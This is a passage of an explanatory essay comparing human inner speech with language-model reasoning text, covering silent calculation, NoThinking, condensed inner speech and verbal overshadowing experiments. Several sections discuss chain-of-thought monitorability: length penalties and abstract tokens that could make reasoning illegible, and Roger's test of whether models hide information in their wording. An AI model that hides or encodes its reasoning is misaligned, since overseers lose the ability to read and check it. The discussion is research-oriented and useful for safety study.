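In the textbook example "So long and thanks for", the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and then "the" a probability of 0.77. Its perplexity on these two tokens is the square root of (1/0.44 × 1/0.77), or about 1.7. This means it was roughly as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 1.7 equally likely tokens each time.

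draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence and found the same strong correlation. A plausible reason is that much of the text on which models learn gives results without the working. To predict the number after "the perimeter is", a model has to compute the perimeter before that token, and every improvement at such places is an improvement in calculating silently. But a correlation across models can't establish this. Models with lower perplexity are usually also larger, with more and better training data, and any of these could improve silent calculation in some other way.

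*Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (Barlark, 2026), an article written by an AI model, summarises the online post's estimates for recent models. Without visible reasoning, one internal OpenAI model can reportedly do tasks that take a person 25 minutes (uncertainty range 15 to 50 minutes). On one benchmark, GPT-6 Astra, reportedly a looped model, scored about 6.6 standard deviations above what the trend in earlier models would predict from its perplexity, which fits OpenAI's finding about architecture. These figures are second-hand, and the tasks differ from Greenblatt's, so the increase from 3.5 to 25 minutes does not measure a growth rate.

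Even if the 25-minute figure is right, it doesn't mean that one forward pass contains 25 minutes' worth of human steps in a row. A person may spend much of that time reading, looking for an approach and working through cases one after another. A model can examine some of those cases in parallel, or recognise a type of problem that the person has to work out from scratch.

### An empty thinking box

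Reasoning models normally put their reasoning between two markers, in what researchers sometimes call a thinking box, and then write a solution for the user. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) filled the box in advance with a single sentence saying that the thinking was finished, and let the model continue from there. They called this method NoThinking and tested it mainly on a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model.

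On two tests of formal theorem proving, the model did about as well as with its usual reasoning, while writing only a little over a quarter as many tokens. On the other tests of mathematics and programming, it did worse when it had one attempt at each problem. The gap closed as the number of attempts grew. Ma and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model makes n attempts, of which c are correct, then

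pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct answer in four attempts, pass@1 is 25% and pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. At the largest k, NoThinking matched ordinary reasoning on every test, with between a half and a fifth of the tokens. That is useful for theorem proving, where a computer can check which attempt is right. It helps less if nobody can tell the good answer from the bad ones.

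NoThinking compared best with ordinary reasoning when tokens were scarce. With about 700 tokens per problem, it scored 51.3% on problems from the 2023 AMC, another American school competition, compared with 28.9% for ordinary reasoning. When a model reached the limit, the software closed the thinking box and forced a final answer. This may explain the gap, since a model in the middle of a long search had to guess. When Ma and colleagues allowed around 3,500 tokens, ordinary reasoning did better on single attempts.

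These experiments are weak evidence about doing without words, because with NoThinking the model still writes out a solution step by step. Those steps come before the final answer and later tokens can use them, so they work as reasoning tokens even though they appear outside the thinking box. The model leaves out the search, second thoughts and checking that normally fill the box. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), cites research in which such second thoughts mostly confirmed what the model already had and rarely changed the final answer. This could explain why leaving them out sometimes hurts performance so little.

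### Models that reason anyway

On a programming test called LiveCodeBench, filling the box in advance hardly shortened the output, apparently because the model did much of the same work outside the box. Draganover faced a harder version of this problem when taking measurements. According to Barlark, the public interfaces of some models offer no reliable way to switch reasoning off, and the models keep writing out explanations. The analysis therefore excluded any Claude model that reasoned in more than 10% of its answers, and marked every such answer from the remaining models wrong. This rule can understate a model's ability to calculate silently by up to ten percentage points.

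Models also have trouble following instructions about how they reason. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, tested 13 models with requests such as writing their reasoning entirely in lowercase or avoiding certain words. The best model complied in 15.4% of cases and the worst in 0.1%. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule, but kept breaking it. In one small open model, control over its reasoning fell more than tenfold during training that rewarded correct answers. The November study by Pachocki and colleagues found that such training can also increase control, as can training on text that other models wrote, so the weakness may not last.

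Models reason step by step mostly because of their training and the form of the prompt. Hu and colleagues describe evidence that models already have the basic reasoning skills before they learn to reason at length, and that the later training mainly teaches them when to use these skills. The number of layers that do useful work stays about the same, and the gains come from writing more tokens rather than from deeper calculation for each one.

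In research that Hu and colleagues cite, models distinguished harder problems from easier ones in their early layers and adjusted how much they reconsidered. But the adjustment is unreliable. On very hard puzzles, some models wrote less even though they had plenty of tokens left. A child who talks to themselves because a task is hard can notice the difficulty before speaking and keep noticing it in silence. A model can also detect difficulty within a single pass, but it has to write to get past the depth limit.

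### Three ways in which words can be optional

Inner speech and reasoning tokens are both optional in the sense that a thinker can skip them when a task is easy. People get through much of an ordinary day without inner speech, and a model can answer an easy problem immediately. But a person who has not found the answer after two seconds of wordless thought can continue for another ten, whereas a model has to produce a token once it has run through its last layer.

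Words could also be optional because something else can replace them in a long or difficult task, as is often true for people. Some of Nedergaard and Lupyan's participants seem to have used finger taps instead of silent reminders, and men with severe aphasia calculated with written digits. The results with rhymes and word lists suggest that the replacement is not always as good. Speaking aloud helps when the task is about the sounds of words, but it is still a form of speech.

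A standard model has no such replacement. It can write digits, computer code or Chinese instead of English, but these are all tokens and return to the first layer in the same way. Meaningless filler tokens let it do more calculation in parallel, but they don't carry a result back. Developers can provide another medium by building a latent-reasoning model like Coconut, but this requires a different design and further training, so a finished standard model can't switch to it.

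Words are optional in the strongest sense if the thinker can choose whether to work in them. People can do this to a fair extent. They can start talking to themselves at will, as volunteers in scanners do on request, and someone who loses track of a sum can switch to speaking aloud or drawing a picture. Stopping at will is probably harder, and to prevent inner speech, experimenters keep the speech system busy rather than just ask people to stop.

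Developers and users mostly decide how much a standard model reasons in words, by setting the level of reasoning effort or by filling the thinking box in advance. The model also influences how much it writes, since it produces the marker that ends its reasoning. But it can't work longer on a problem without writing more, because every token passes through the same number of layers.

Some experimental designs relax this restriction. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* describes the Universal Transformer of 2018, which can repeat a layer a different number of times for different tokens. After each round, a small trained function gives a probability of stopping. The model adds up these probabilities and moves on when the total passes a threshold or when it reaches a fixed maximum number of rounds. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 and a threshold of 0.9, it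 would stop after the third round. In a 2025 design called Mixture-of-Recursions, a trained component sets the number of rounds for each token, and the same word can get one round in one sentence and three in another. Such a model can do more silent work on a hard token, up to the maximum. Ouro, a looped model that anyone can download, also has a trained exit, but the published software runs all four rounds before selecting which round's result to use.

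## Condensed inner speech and shortened reasoning text

People who think in words often use far fewer than they would need to explain the same thought to someone else. The person who solved the triangle problem with a few number words never mentioned sides, squares or Pythagoras. Whether a model could reason with such fragments depends on what a person uses to supply the missing information.

### Keeping the predicate

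Vygotsky (1934) held that inner speech has its own syntax. It tends to omit the subject of a sentence and the words attached to it, and to keep the predicate, which tells what the subject is or does. People waiting at a bus stop, for example, are more likely to say "Coming" than "The bus for which we are waiting is coming", because they all know what they are waiting for.

Vygotsky used the bus example, which is about speaking aloud, to explain why inner speech can be so short. Speakers can leave out the subject if their listeners already have it in mind. In an extreme case from Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, Levin chalks only the first letters of the words in a long question, and Kitty reads it correctly. People with different things on their minds would misunderstand such fragments. Someone talking to themselves doesn't run that risk, because speaker and listener always have the same thing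 in mind.

On this explanation, condensation depends on shared knowledge and is not unique to inner speech. The Stanford entry gives the example of "Here!", which people say both aloud and silently when they find something they had lost. Vygotsky also thought that single words take on more meaning in inner speech. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough illustrate this with "interview", which could stand for an appointment and the worry, hopes and need to prepare that come with it.

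Fernyhough later turned the idea into a scale that runs from expanded inner speech, which keeps much of the sound and turn-taking of conversation, to condensed inner speech, in which the sounds have faded and little grammar remains. He proposed that people's inner speech is normally condensed and expands when they are under stress or face a difficult problem.

*The ConDialInt Model* (Grandchamp, Rapin and colleagues, 2019) relates the degree of condensation to the stages of speaking. A speaker first plans a meaning, then finds words and grammar for it, and then plans the movements of the mouth. If the process stops after the first stage, the inner speech is fully condensed. If it stops just before the mouth moves, the person experiences a voice with sounds and rhythm. Stopping between these points would produce semi-condensed forms. Some researchers count unsymbolized thinking, the definite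 but wordless thoughts in Heavey and Hurlburt's samples, as the most condensed form of inner speech. The line between very short inner speech and no inner speech therefore depends partly on how inner speech is defined.

Researchers can use slips of the tongue to test how much phonetic detail inner speech retains. When people recite tongue-twisters aloud, they say "leaf" for "reef" more often than "beef" for "reef", because "l" sounds more like "r" than "b" does. Oppenheim and Dell found no such preference in the slips people reported when reciting silently, which suggests that inner speech lacks some of the detail of pronunciation. Another experiment did find the preference. In both experiments, people recited set phrases on request, so the results are limited evidence about the fragments of inner speech that arise spontaneously.

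The evidence that inner speech is normally condensed is weaker. *Concepts, abstractness and inner speech* reports that condensation reliably appears as a separate factor when people answer questionnaires about their inner speech, but such answers partly reflect what people believe about their minds. *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking* (Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey, 2013) describes a randomly sampled moment in which someone was silently speaking a full sentence.

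### Vygotsky's missing evidence

Vygotsky's evidence came from children talking to themselves. He reported that at age three this talk hardly differs from talk to others, and that by seven it is very hard for anyone else to follow. He wrote that the tendency to drop the subjects of sentences appeared throughout his experiments.

The philosopher Daniel Gregory tried to trace the sources for Vygotsky's theory. Vygotsky cites an experiment by Watson as evidence that adults who think aloud sound strikingly like children talking to themselves, but Gregory could not find the experiment. The most likely source is a 1919 textbook in which Watson only remarks that some adults move their lips while thinking, and speculates that silent speech might be too abbreviated to recognise. For the claim that children's talk and inner speech serve the same function in solving problems, Vygotsky refers to a paper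 he wrote with Alexander Luria. That paper is barely longer than a page and does not give the children's ages. Vygotsky was dying of tuberculosis when he wrote the book, and an editor attributes its poor references to his illness.

Gregory accepts that later research supports much of the developmental account, with complications. In one study, the rate of whispering and muttering rose from 13.4% among five-year-olds to a peak of 28.2% among nine-year-olds, though Vygotsky thought the change was complete by that age. Support for his timetable is also not direct evidence that adult inner speech leaves out grammatical subjects. Gregory argues that Vygotsky's data fit a rival theory equally well, in which children's talk is replaced by imagined speech, a different kind of thing. If that theory is right, the grammar of a seven-year-old's muttering would be a less certain guide to an adult's inner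 speech.

### Four thousand words a minute

A much-repeated figure for the speed of inner speech, more than 4,000 words a minute, comes from a 1990 experiment by the psychologist Korba. People solved verbal problems silently while Korba recorded electrical activity in their speech muscles. They then reported the fragments of inner speech they had used and expanded these into a full statement of how they had solved the problem. The figure is how fast they would have had to speak to say the full statement aloud in the time they took to solve the problem silently.

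With invented numbers, suppose a person solves a problem in three seconds, remembers six words of inner speech and needs 200 words to explain the solution:

6 words ÷ 3 seconds = 120 words per minute

200 words ÷ 3 seconds = 4,000 words per minute

Only the first figure is a rate of inner speech. The second is how fast the person would have had to talk to say the whole explanation in that time. The title of an online post by Curionic, *Inner speech can clock in at 4,000 words per minute*, makes the common mistake of presenting the second figure as a rate of inner speech.

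The figure may overstate how condensed inner speech is, because people wrote the long version afterwards and it may include steps that they worked out without words or added later because an explanation needed them. In *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016) found that inner speech in full sentences was only slightly faster than speaking aloud, and attributed the difference to the time it takes to move the mouth.

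### What a model can leave out

A person can drop words from inner speech without losing the content. In Frankish's party example, "I can't face that" is enough because the person still has Henry, the evening and the decision in mind.

At each step, a standard model can use only the text and what it can recompute from it. The text can still be shortened a lot. If the question asks for the longest side of the triangle, the model can write just "13", because the question supplies the subject. The model can also omit a result that one forward pass can easily recompute. But it has to write any result that a later pass must start from. In the twenty-step example, it has to write the 62 but can omit the words "the current number is now".

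In principle, a model can drop grammar from its reasoning text with little loss of accuracy, but dropping some intermediate results would make it less accurate. In practice, dropping grammar may also reduce accuracy, because models learned to reason from ordinary text and may handle unfamiliar shorthand badly.

### Longer and shorter versions of the same reasoning

Comparing long and short answers directly is misleading, because models write more when they have trouble answering. In one small Qwen model, the correlation between length and correctness was −0.25. To remove this effect, Wang and Reid had 25 models answer the same questions many times (*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, 2026). They then paired shorter and longer answers from the same model that followed the same plan, where the longer answer had at least 1.5 times as many tokens. Other language models judged whether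 the plans matched.

On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, the longer answers of 13 independently trained reasoning models were right about as often as the shorter ones (0.5 percentage points less). In the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, the longer answers were right 1.9 points more often. Models without reasoning training showed no clear effect of length on MATH-500, but two of them scored 7.9 and 4.6 points higher with longer answers on the easier GSM8K problems.

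Wang and Reid also looked at what the additional tokens contained. Where longer answers did better, they more often included checks, such as putting a result back into the original equation. Restating or elaborating a step made no difference. A model can apparently leave out much of its padding without doing worse, though it still wrote the shorter answers in these pairs in its normal style.

In a second experiment, Wang and Reid had models rewrite the same reasoning in a concise and a verbose version. They masked the numbers so that a model could not copy the answer, then gave one version to one of four models to finish. Across eight tests, the verbose version typically raised scores by 1 to 4 points when a language model had checked that the two versions were equivalent. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, but a few were large in either direction. With the verbose version,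 OLMo-2-7B gained 27.6 points on joining letters, while a Qwen model lost 20.6 on tracking coin flips.

Wang and Reid then used a harsher form of masking, replacing every number with a single placeholder. On four arithmetic tests, the advantage of the verbose version grew by a median factor of 3.24. For one Qwen model on simple word problems, it rose from 0.5 to 22.6 points. Without its numbers, a line like "12 + 8 = 20" gives the model almost no information, but a sentence about buying more apples still indicates that it should add. They treat the result as a stress test because such text is very unlike what models normally process. The settings also differed, with more randomness in token selection, so the factor of 3.24 is not a precise measure of what the words contribute.

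Length alone did not help. In a related test with six models, Wang and Reid padded the concise version to about 119 words with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Accuracy stayed within 5 points of what it was without the padding. Every model was more accurate with real reasoning of about 139 words than with the padded text, by 2 to 25 points.

These results fit the view that wordy reasoning stores some information twice, once in the numbers and again in the sentences around them. The second copy helps little while the first is intact. A person who loses track of a number can often recover it from memories that were never put into words, but a model has to recover it from the text.

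### Rewording and random gaps

A model might also depend on its exact wording in ways a reader would not notice. For example, it could use a bulleted list to store one fact and a numbered list to store another. Fabien Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, tested this at Anthropic. He had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword 10,000 correct pieces of mathematical reasoning by an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the reworded reasoning and another on the originals.

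The two copies scored almost the same on a mathematics test. Roger's estimates in the discussion under the post imply a gap of about 1.4 percentage points, whereas doing without reasoning text lowered the score by more than 50 points. He argued that the rewording must have broken at least a fifth of any such code, so a code could account for at most about 5 × 1.4 = 7 points.

Roger also deleted words at random from the training texts for a weaker model. Removing 5% of the words lowered its accuracy slightly, and removing 20% lowered it much more. Random deletion is quite unlike Vygotsky's condensation, because it is as likely to remove a minus sign as "the". The model also had to learn to write the damaged text, so the result partly reflects how hard such text is to imitate. Roger considered the evidence ambiguous.

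Changing the form of a model's reasoning can affect its performance even when no content is missing. In an exploratory test, Roger asked the reasoning model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, and accuracy fell by 7%. So even shorthand that contains everything a model needs could hurt its performance until training has made the shorthand familiar.

### Students who say "Two atoms"

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, February 2026) compared people's spoken thoughts with a model's imitations. The 630 spoken remarks came from ten students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark. They gave it either the previous remark alone or that remark with the problem, the student's entries and the tutor's feedback.

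GPT-4.1's imitations were much longer than the students' real remarks. Where one student said only "Two atoms", the model wrote that it would lay everything out step by step, then went through the whole problem. Borchers and colleagues measured similarity in meaning by converting each remark to a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Very similar remarks score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0. The imitations scored 0.16 against the students' remarks with little context and 0.19 with more. They were also much more similar to what came before them than the students' remarks were, by 0.22 with little context and 0.44 with more.

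Vygotsky's principle implies that remarks should get shorter as more of the subject is already known, but GPT-4.1's remarks got longer in the second condition, when it was given the whole problem. Its average estimate of the students' chance of getting the next step right also rose, from 69% with little context to 83% with more, while the true figure was about 36%.

Borchers and colleagues suggest that the students' remarks were fragmentary because working memory and attention are limited, while the model had learned from experts' polished solutions. The study is narrow because the students were speaking aloud and GPT-4.1 was playing a part instead of reasoning for itself. But it supports the idea that a model writes in full sentences because it learned from texts written that way, and that it may not need them to reach its next step.

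### Shortening by habit and by reward

If full sentences are largely a habit, training can change it. A developer who wants to save tokens can subtract a small penalty λ for each one. With n reasoning tokens, the average reward is then

P(correct answer) − λn

With λ = 0.0001, cutting the reasoning from 2,000 tokens to 500 reduces the length penalty by 0.15, so training would favour the shorter text unless the chance of a correct answer fell by more than 15 percentage points. The formula does not measure whether a person could follow the shorter text. Training might remove padding first, but it could also replace clear words with private abbreviations, or remove the checks that helped in Wang and Reid's study if the penalty for their length outweighed the accuracy they added.

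In Vygotsky's account, people condense their inner speech because it no longer has to serve a listener and they already know what it is about. They can also go back to full sentences when a problem gets hard. Watson speculated that silent speech shortens as other skills do, with people finding every possible short cut by trial and error. His idea is closer to how a length penalty shortens a model's reasoning text.

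Roger's test provides little evidence about strong pressure of this kind. A commenter objected that nothing would push a model without a length penalty to hide reasoning in its wording. Roger replied that users could control the length of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning to some extent, but that the texts in his test were generated with a large token budget. He agreed that repeating the experiment with a smaller budget would be interesting.

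Abstract chain of thought, a method that Ramji and colleagues published in 2026, does more than shorten English. As Sheffield and colleagues describe it, the method expands the model's vocabulary with tokens that did not get their meaning from ordinary text. A word used in inner speech, such as "interview", may have private associations, but other people still know the word, whereas an abstract token gets its meaning only from later training.

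A larger vocabulary alone adds little capacity. Doubling the Qwen3 vocabulary would raise the most information one token can carry from 17.2 to 18.2 bits, and ordinary reasoning text carries far less than that per token. Any large saving would have to come from using tokens more efficiently than English does. Researchers could still count and copy the abstract tokens, but they could not read them as text. The tokens therefore count as unreadable under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, and a long series of them adds to a model's opaque serial depth.

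Ordinary tokens can become unreadable too. In November 2026, Sheffield and colleagues listed aggressive length penalties among the kinds of training that could make reasoning text illegible in practice. They described very illegible reasoning as a possible development, not the normal condition of current models. Their rule also lets developers train a new model on the output of one whose reasoning is already garbled, so a model could learn an unreadable style without being trained with a length penalty itself.

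## Tasks on which thinking in words does harm

Models are usually less accurate when they can't write out their reasoning, but people do worse on a few kinds of task when they put their thoughts into words. Psychologists have proposed causes for several of these cases. If one of those causes is also present in a model, written reasoning should lower the model's accuracy on the same task.

### Describing a bank robber

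In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. After a 20-minute filler task, half of them spent five minutes writing a description of the robber, while the others did an unrelated writing task. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of a line-up of eight faces. Those who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to identify him correctly. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

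Later experiments often found a smaller effect, so Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) repeated the study in dozens of laboratories for *Registered Replication Report*, and every laboratory registered its plans before collecting data. In the first round, people in 31 laboratories described the robber immediately after the video, then did a crossword for 20 minutes before they saw the line-up. One laboratory noticed that the shared plan had the order wrong, because the experiment they meant to copy had the filler task first and the description just before the line-up. In a second round, 22 laboratories used the correct order, which made it possible to compare the two.

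Describing the robber lowered correct identifications by 4.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2) when the crossword came between the description and the line-up, and by 16.3 points (12.1 to 20.5) when the description came just before the line-up. Every laboratory found the larger effect in the same direction. The smaller effect was visible only in the pooled data, since each laboratory's own result was compatible with no effect. Reversing the order of the crossword and the description changed both the wait before the description and the wait after it, so the experiments cannot show which wait matters.

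*Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, which used different material from this video, also reports fewer correct identifications after a description, in both age groups. But *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* notes that describing a person sometimes helps people recognise them later.

### Why a description might hurt

In *Why do words hurt?*, Chin and Schooler (2008) compare three explanations of verbal overshadowing. According to the content account, people confuse what they wrote with what they saw, so an inaccurate description interferes with their memory of a face. In a wine-tasting experiment that supports this account, describing a wine made it harder to recognise for people who drank wine regularly but had no training. It did not impair recognition for trained tasters, who had the words for what they tasted, or for people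 who did not drink wine and had noticed less to begin with.

The content account does not easily explain some other results. In many studies, people who wrote better descriptions were no better at recognising the face. Describing one of two faces also made people worse at recognising the other, and describing a car made them worse at recognising a face they had not described.

The processing account explains these results better. People recognise a face mainly by how its parts fit together, but they describe it feature by feature. Describing it may lead them to look at the faces in the line-up feature by feature too. In one experiment, people looked at large letters made up of small ones, without describing anything. Those who read out the small letters were then worse at identifying the robber than a control group, and those who read out the large letters were better. After someone describes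 a face, a delay, some music or a maze can remove the harm. This fits the weaker effect that Alogna and colleagues found when people did a crossword before the line-up.

The criterion account is that describing a face makes people more cautious about choosing anyone. In one study, people who had described the culprit were more accurate when the line-up did not include him, because they more often chose nobody. When people had to choose someone, describing him no longer did harm. But other studies have found harm with a forced choice, so caution cannot be the whole cause. It may still have contributed to the replication results, in which people who had described the robber and failed to identify him were more likely than the control group to say he was absent and less likely to pick the wrong man. Chin and Schooler expect different causes to operate in different situations.

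### Grammars, exceptions and apartments

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, review other tasks in which verbal thinking can worsen people's performance. One uses an artificial grammar, a diagram of points joined by lettered arrows. Following the arrows from start to finish spells a valid string, such as DGBDC. After studying some valid strings, people can judge whether new ones are valid with better than chance accuracy, without being able to explain how. In a 1993 experiment, people who tried to put their knowledge into words did worse. Telling people to look for the rules also worsened performance in some studies, but not in others. The proposed explanation is that people pick up many small regularities in the strings, and verbalising pushes them to look for a single definite rule instead.

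Explaining can also slow learning when a rule has exceptions. Joseph Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder had people learn to sort vehicles into two groups. A simple rule fitted most of the vehicles, and each vehicle also had a unique feature that people could use to memorise its group. Those asked to explain the groupings learned more slowly and made more errors, apparently because explaining led them to keep looking for a general rule. Looking for a general rule helps when the pattern has no exceptions.

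The most disputed case is choosing between options. Ap Dijksterhuis (2004) showed people 48 statements about four apartments, each statement for four seconds, and asked them to choose the best apartment. People who did a distracting task first made better choices than people who deliberated. Dijksterhuis proposed that conscious thought can handle only a few features at a time, while unconscious thought keeps weighing many of them during the distraction. In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues found no such advantage in a study of 399 people, and showed that the earlier positive results came mostly from small studies. The finding is therefore too doubtful to support a prediction about models.

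An experiment with strawberry jams tested the effect of giving reasons rather than of deliberating in general. People who listed and analysed why they liked or disliked each jam gave ratings further from those of expert tasters than did people who only tasted the jams. This result does not depend on people weighing options unconsciously while distracted, so the failed replication is not direct evidence against it.

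### Two conditions for harm in models

Liu and colleagues predict that written reasoning will harm a model on a task if verbal thinking makes people worse at it and the constraint responsible also applies to the model. They tested six tasks and expected harm mainly on the three involving faces, grammars and rules with exceptions. Language describes fine visual detail badly, and it favours simple, broad patterns over complex or exceptional ones. Models that learn from language are likely to share these limits. They thought the human constraints were less likely to apply to models on the other three tasks.

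The models were mostly leading ones from 2024. They answered each problem either immediately, in at most ten tokens, or after reasoning, usually with a limit of 1,000 tokens. The table shows results for the three models that did all six tasks, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Task and measure | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammars, % correct | 87.5 → 64.4 | 65.9 → 67.7 | 70.7 → 62.7 |
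| Matching faces, % correct | 64.0 → 51.2 | 97.8 → 94.8 | 44.0 → 29.6 |
| Vehicles with exceptions, rounds needed | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Logical inconsistency (largest set), % correct | 53.2 → 93.9 | 65.2 → 67.5 | 62.7 → 58.8 |
| Tilted cups, % correct | 38 → 40 | 42 → 38 | 42 → 38 |
| Apartments (medium difficulty), % correct | 57 → 56 | 62 → 72 | 57 → 58 |

### Letter strings

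For the grammar task, Liu and colleagues generated 100 random grammars. The model saw 15 valid strings from a grammar and had to judge whether a new string was valid. Half of the 44 test strings for each grammar were valid and the rest had one wrong letter, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it reasoned first. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 6 points and the larger Llama 3.1 model lost 9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not get worse, but its accuracy without reasoning was not particularly high.

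One of GPT-4o's wrong answers shows how the reasoning could mislead it. The model wrote that all 15 example strings had seven letters, when nine were shorter, and then rejected a valid string for having only six. Although this looks like the human tendency to settle on a definite rule, a person would hardly make that mistake with the strings in view. Models read tokens, which can contain several letters, so they may miscount letters for reasons unrelated to thinking in words.

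Without reasoning, a model can compare the new string with all the examples in parallel and combine many weak regularities. When it reasons in writing, it tends to state some of these regularities explicitly, and later tokens can build on a false statement. This would be similar to the proposed cause in humans, but the experiment does not isolate it. When the researchers told GPT-4o to look at pairs of neighbouring letters, which hold much of the strings' structure, its accuracy with reasoning rose only to 68.4%. Reasoning also lowered accuracy on somewhat simpler grammars, but not on the simplest, where GPT-4o was always right with or without it.

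### Faces that fit one description

In the face task, the model had to pick which of five pictures showed the same person as a first picture. Liu and colleagues generated 500 problems with an image model and made every face within a problem fit the same description, including age group, eye colour and type of hair. All six models did worse with reasoning, though one model's drop could easily be chance. Even without reasoning, two models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, often because they answered that all the pictures showed the same person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rate more than doubled with reasoning, from 2.2% to 5.2%.

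GPT-4o was right 64% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. In the 1990 study, people who had not described the robber were also right 64% of the time, while those who had written a description were right 38% of the time. The tasks are quite different, though. The people had to remember a face, but the pictures stayed in the model's input, so words could not have distorted a fading memory. The model also had to pick one of the pictures, so greater caution is unlikely to explain its drop in accuracy.

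A closer human comparison comes from *Let's talk about faces*, where people talked about faces with a partner and later judged whether two pictures in front of them showed the same person. They did slightly worse after the conversation, possibly just because they were tired.

Of the three human explanations, the processing account fits the models best. In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-4o compared hairstyle and ear shape and chose the wrong person. But reasoning also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 61% to 32%, a much larger drop than before, on 100 problems in which the faces had different descriptions and hair colour or age alone could often rule out a wrong answer. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the harm comes from faces that words cannot tell apart. The model may have described the pictures inaccurately or lost track of which was which. Confusion about their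 order cannot explain everything, because reasoning also lowered accuracy from 72% to 62% when the model only had to say whether two pictures showed the same person.

### Licence plates and jungles

In the vehicle task, the model saw ten vehicles one at a time, assigned each to class A or B, and was told whether it was right. It repeated this with the vehicles in a new order each round until it got all ten right or had completed 15 rounds. Descriptions such as "drives in jungles" or "drives on glaciers" suggested a rule about warm and cold climates that worked for 80% of the vehicles. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate. All earlier answers and corrections stayed in the input, so from the second round the model could look up each plate and copy the right class.

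GPT-4o normally did this when it answered immediately, and needed 2.9 rounds on average. When it reasoned first, it needed 12.5 rounds and often never finished. Reasoning gave better results than immediate answers in the first round, when a general rule is the best available guide. After that, its accuracy levelled off at about eight vehicles out of ten, the share that fits the climate rule.

Liu and colleagues then told GPT-4o to focus on the licence plates and check whether it had seen the same one before. In all 15 trials, it got every vehicle right in the second round, with or without reasoning. The model could therefore do the task while reasoning, and the harm came from the rule it was following. This is better evidence of a shared cause than the drop itself, because removing the suspected cause also removed the harm. The parallel isn't exact, since people gave explanations after feedback,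 while the model reasoned before each answer.

### Three mixed results

People are worse at noticing that two statements contradict each other after they have tried to explain how both could be true. For example, "If it rains, then it is always the case that the match stops" contradicts "It rains, but it is not the case that the match stops". Liu and colleagues built 3,216 problems of this kind, half of them with a real contradiction. GPT-4o gained 41 points from reasoning on the largest set of problems, and Llama 3.1 70B gained 26. Liu and colleagues attribute such gains to the logic in the models' training data, since the people in the original study had no training in logic. GPT-4o's score also had little room to fall, because its answers without reasoning were barely better than guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did best without reasoning, lost about five points on each of the two larger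 sets when it reasoned.

In the cup task, two glasses have different shapes, and one contains water. People judge how full the other must be for both to spill at the same angle, and they do this better when they imagine tilting the glasses than when they reason in words. The researchers had the models choose from four marked water levels, whereas people could choose any level. The five models scored between 31% and 42% with or without reasoning, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The models had never tilted a glass, so they probably had no motor intuition for words to disrupt.

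For the apartments, the researchers used 320 statements instead of 48 and left them all in view. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10 to 14 points from reasoning, depending on how close the best two apartments were. Claude 3 Opus mostly gained, and GPT-4o changed little except on the easiest problems, where it gained 7 points. The models could add up the value of each feature, which people could not do after seeing each statement for a few seconds. Nieuwenstein's results suggest a simpler reason for the mismatch: deliberation may not have been harming people.

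In the version published in 2025, Liu and colleagues describe the effects on these last three tasks as mixed, with positive, neutral and negative changes. Their results do not support a neat division into three tasks where reasoning hurts and three where it helps.

### How far the two conditions predict anything

The most prominent figure in the paper, a drop of 36.3 points on the grammar task, comes from comparing two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o answering immediately scored 94.0% on the same 440 problems. The researchers could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so the gap could reflect other differences between the models. A better comparison, in an appendix, tests GPT-4o both ways on what appear to be the same problems. Its score fell from 94.0% to 62.5% when it reasoned first, a drop of 31.5 points. Reasoning can therefore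 produce most of a gap that size within one model, but how much it lowered o1-preview's score is unknown.

The second condition is harder to test because experimenters must judge whether a model shares a human constraint. Liu and colleagues' conference poster gives a short, plausible reason for each match and mismatch. But if GPT-4o had got worse at spotting contradictions, they could have said that models, like people, are too easily persuaded by their own explanations. A stronger test would add or remove the constraint while keeping the task the same. The licence-plate instruction comes close. For the apartments, experimenters could hide most of the statements from the model before it starts to reason, and see whether reasoning then does harm.

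Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the tasks could explain why the models' results on three of them did not match the human results. The changes also make the matching results weaker evidence that models and humans do worse for the same reason. Memory may be part of what causes the human effect in the face task, but the models still got worse when the task didn't require it, so their decline may have a different cause.

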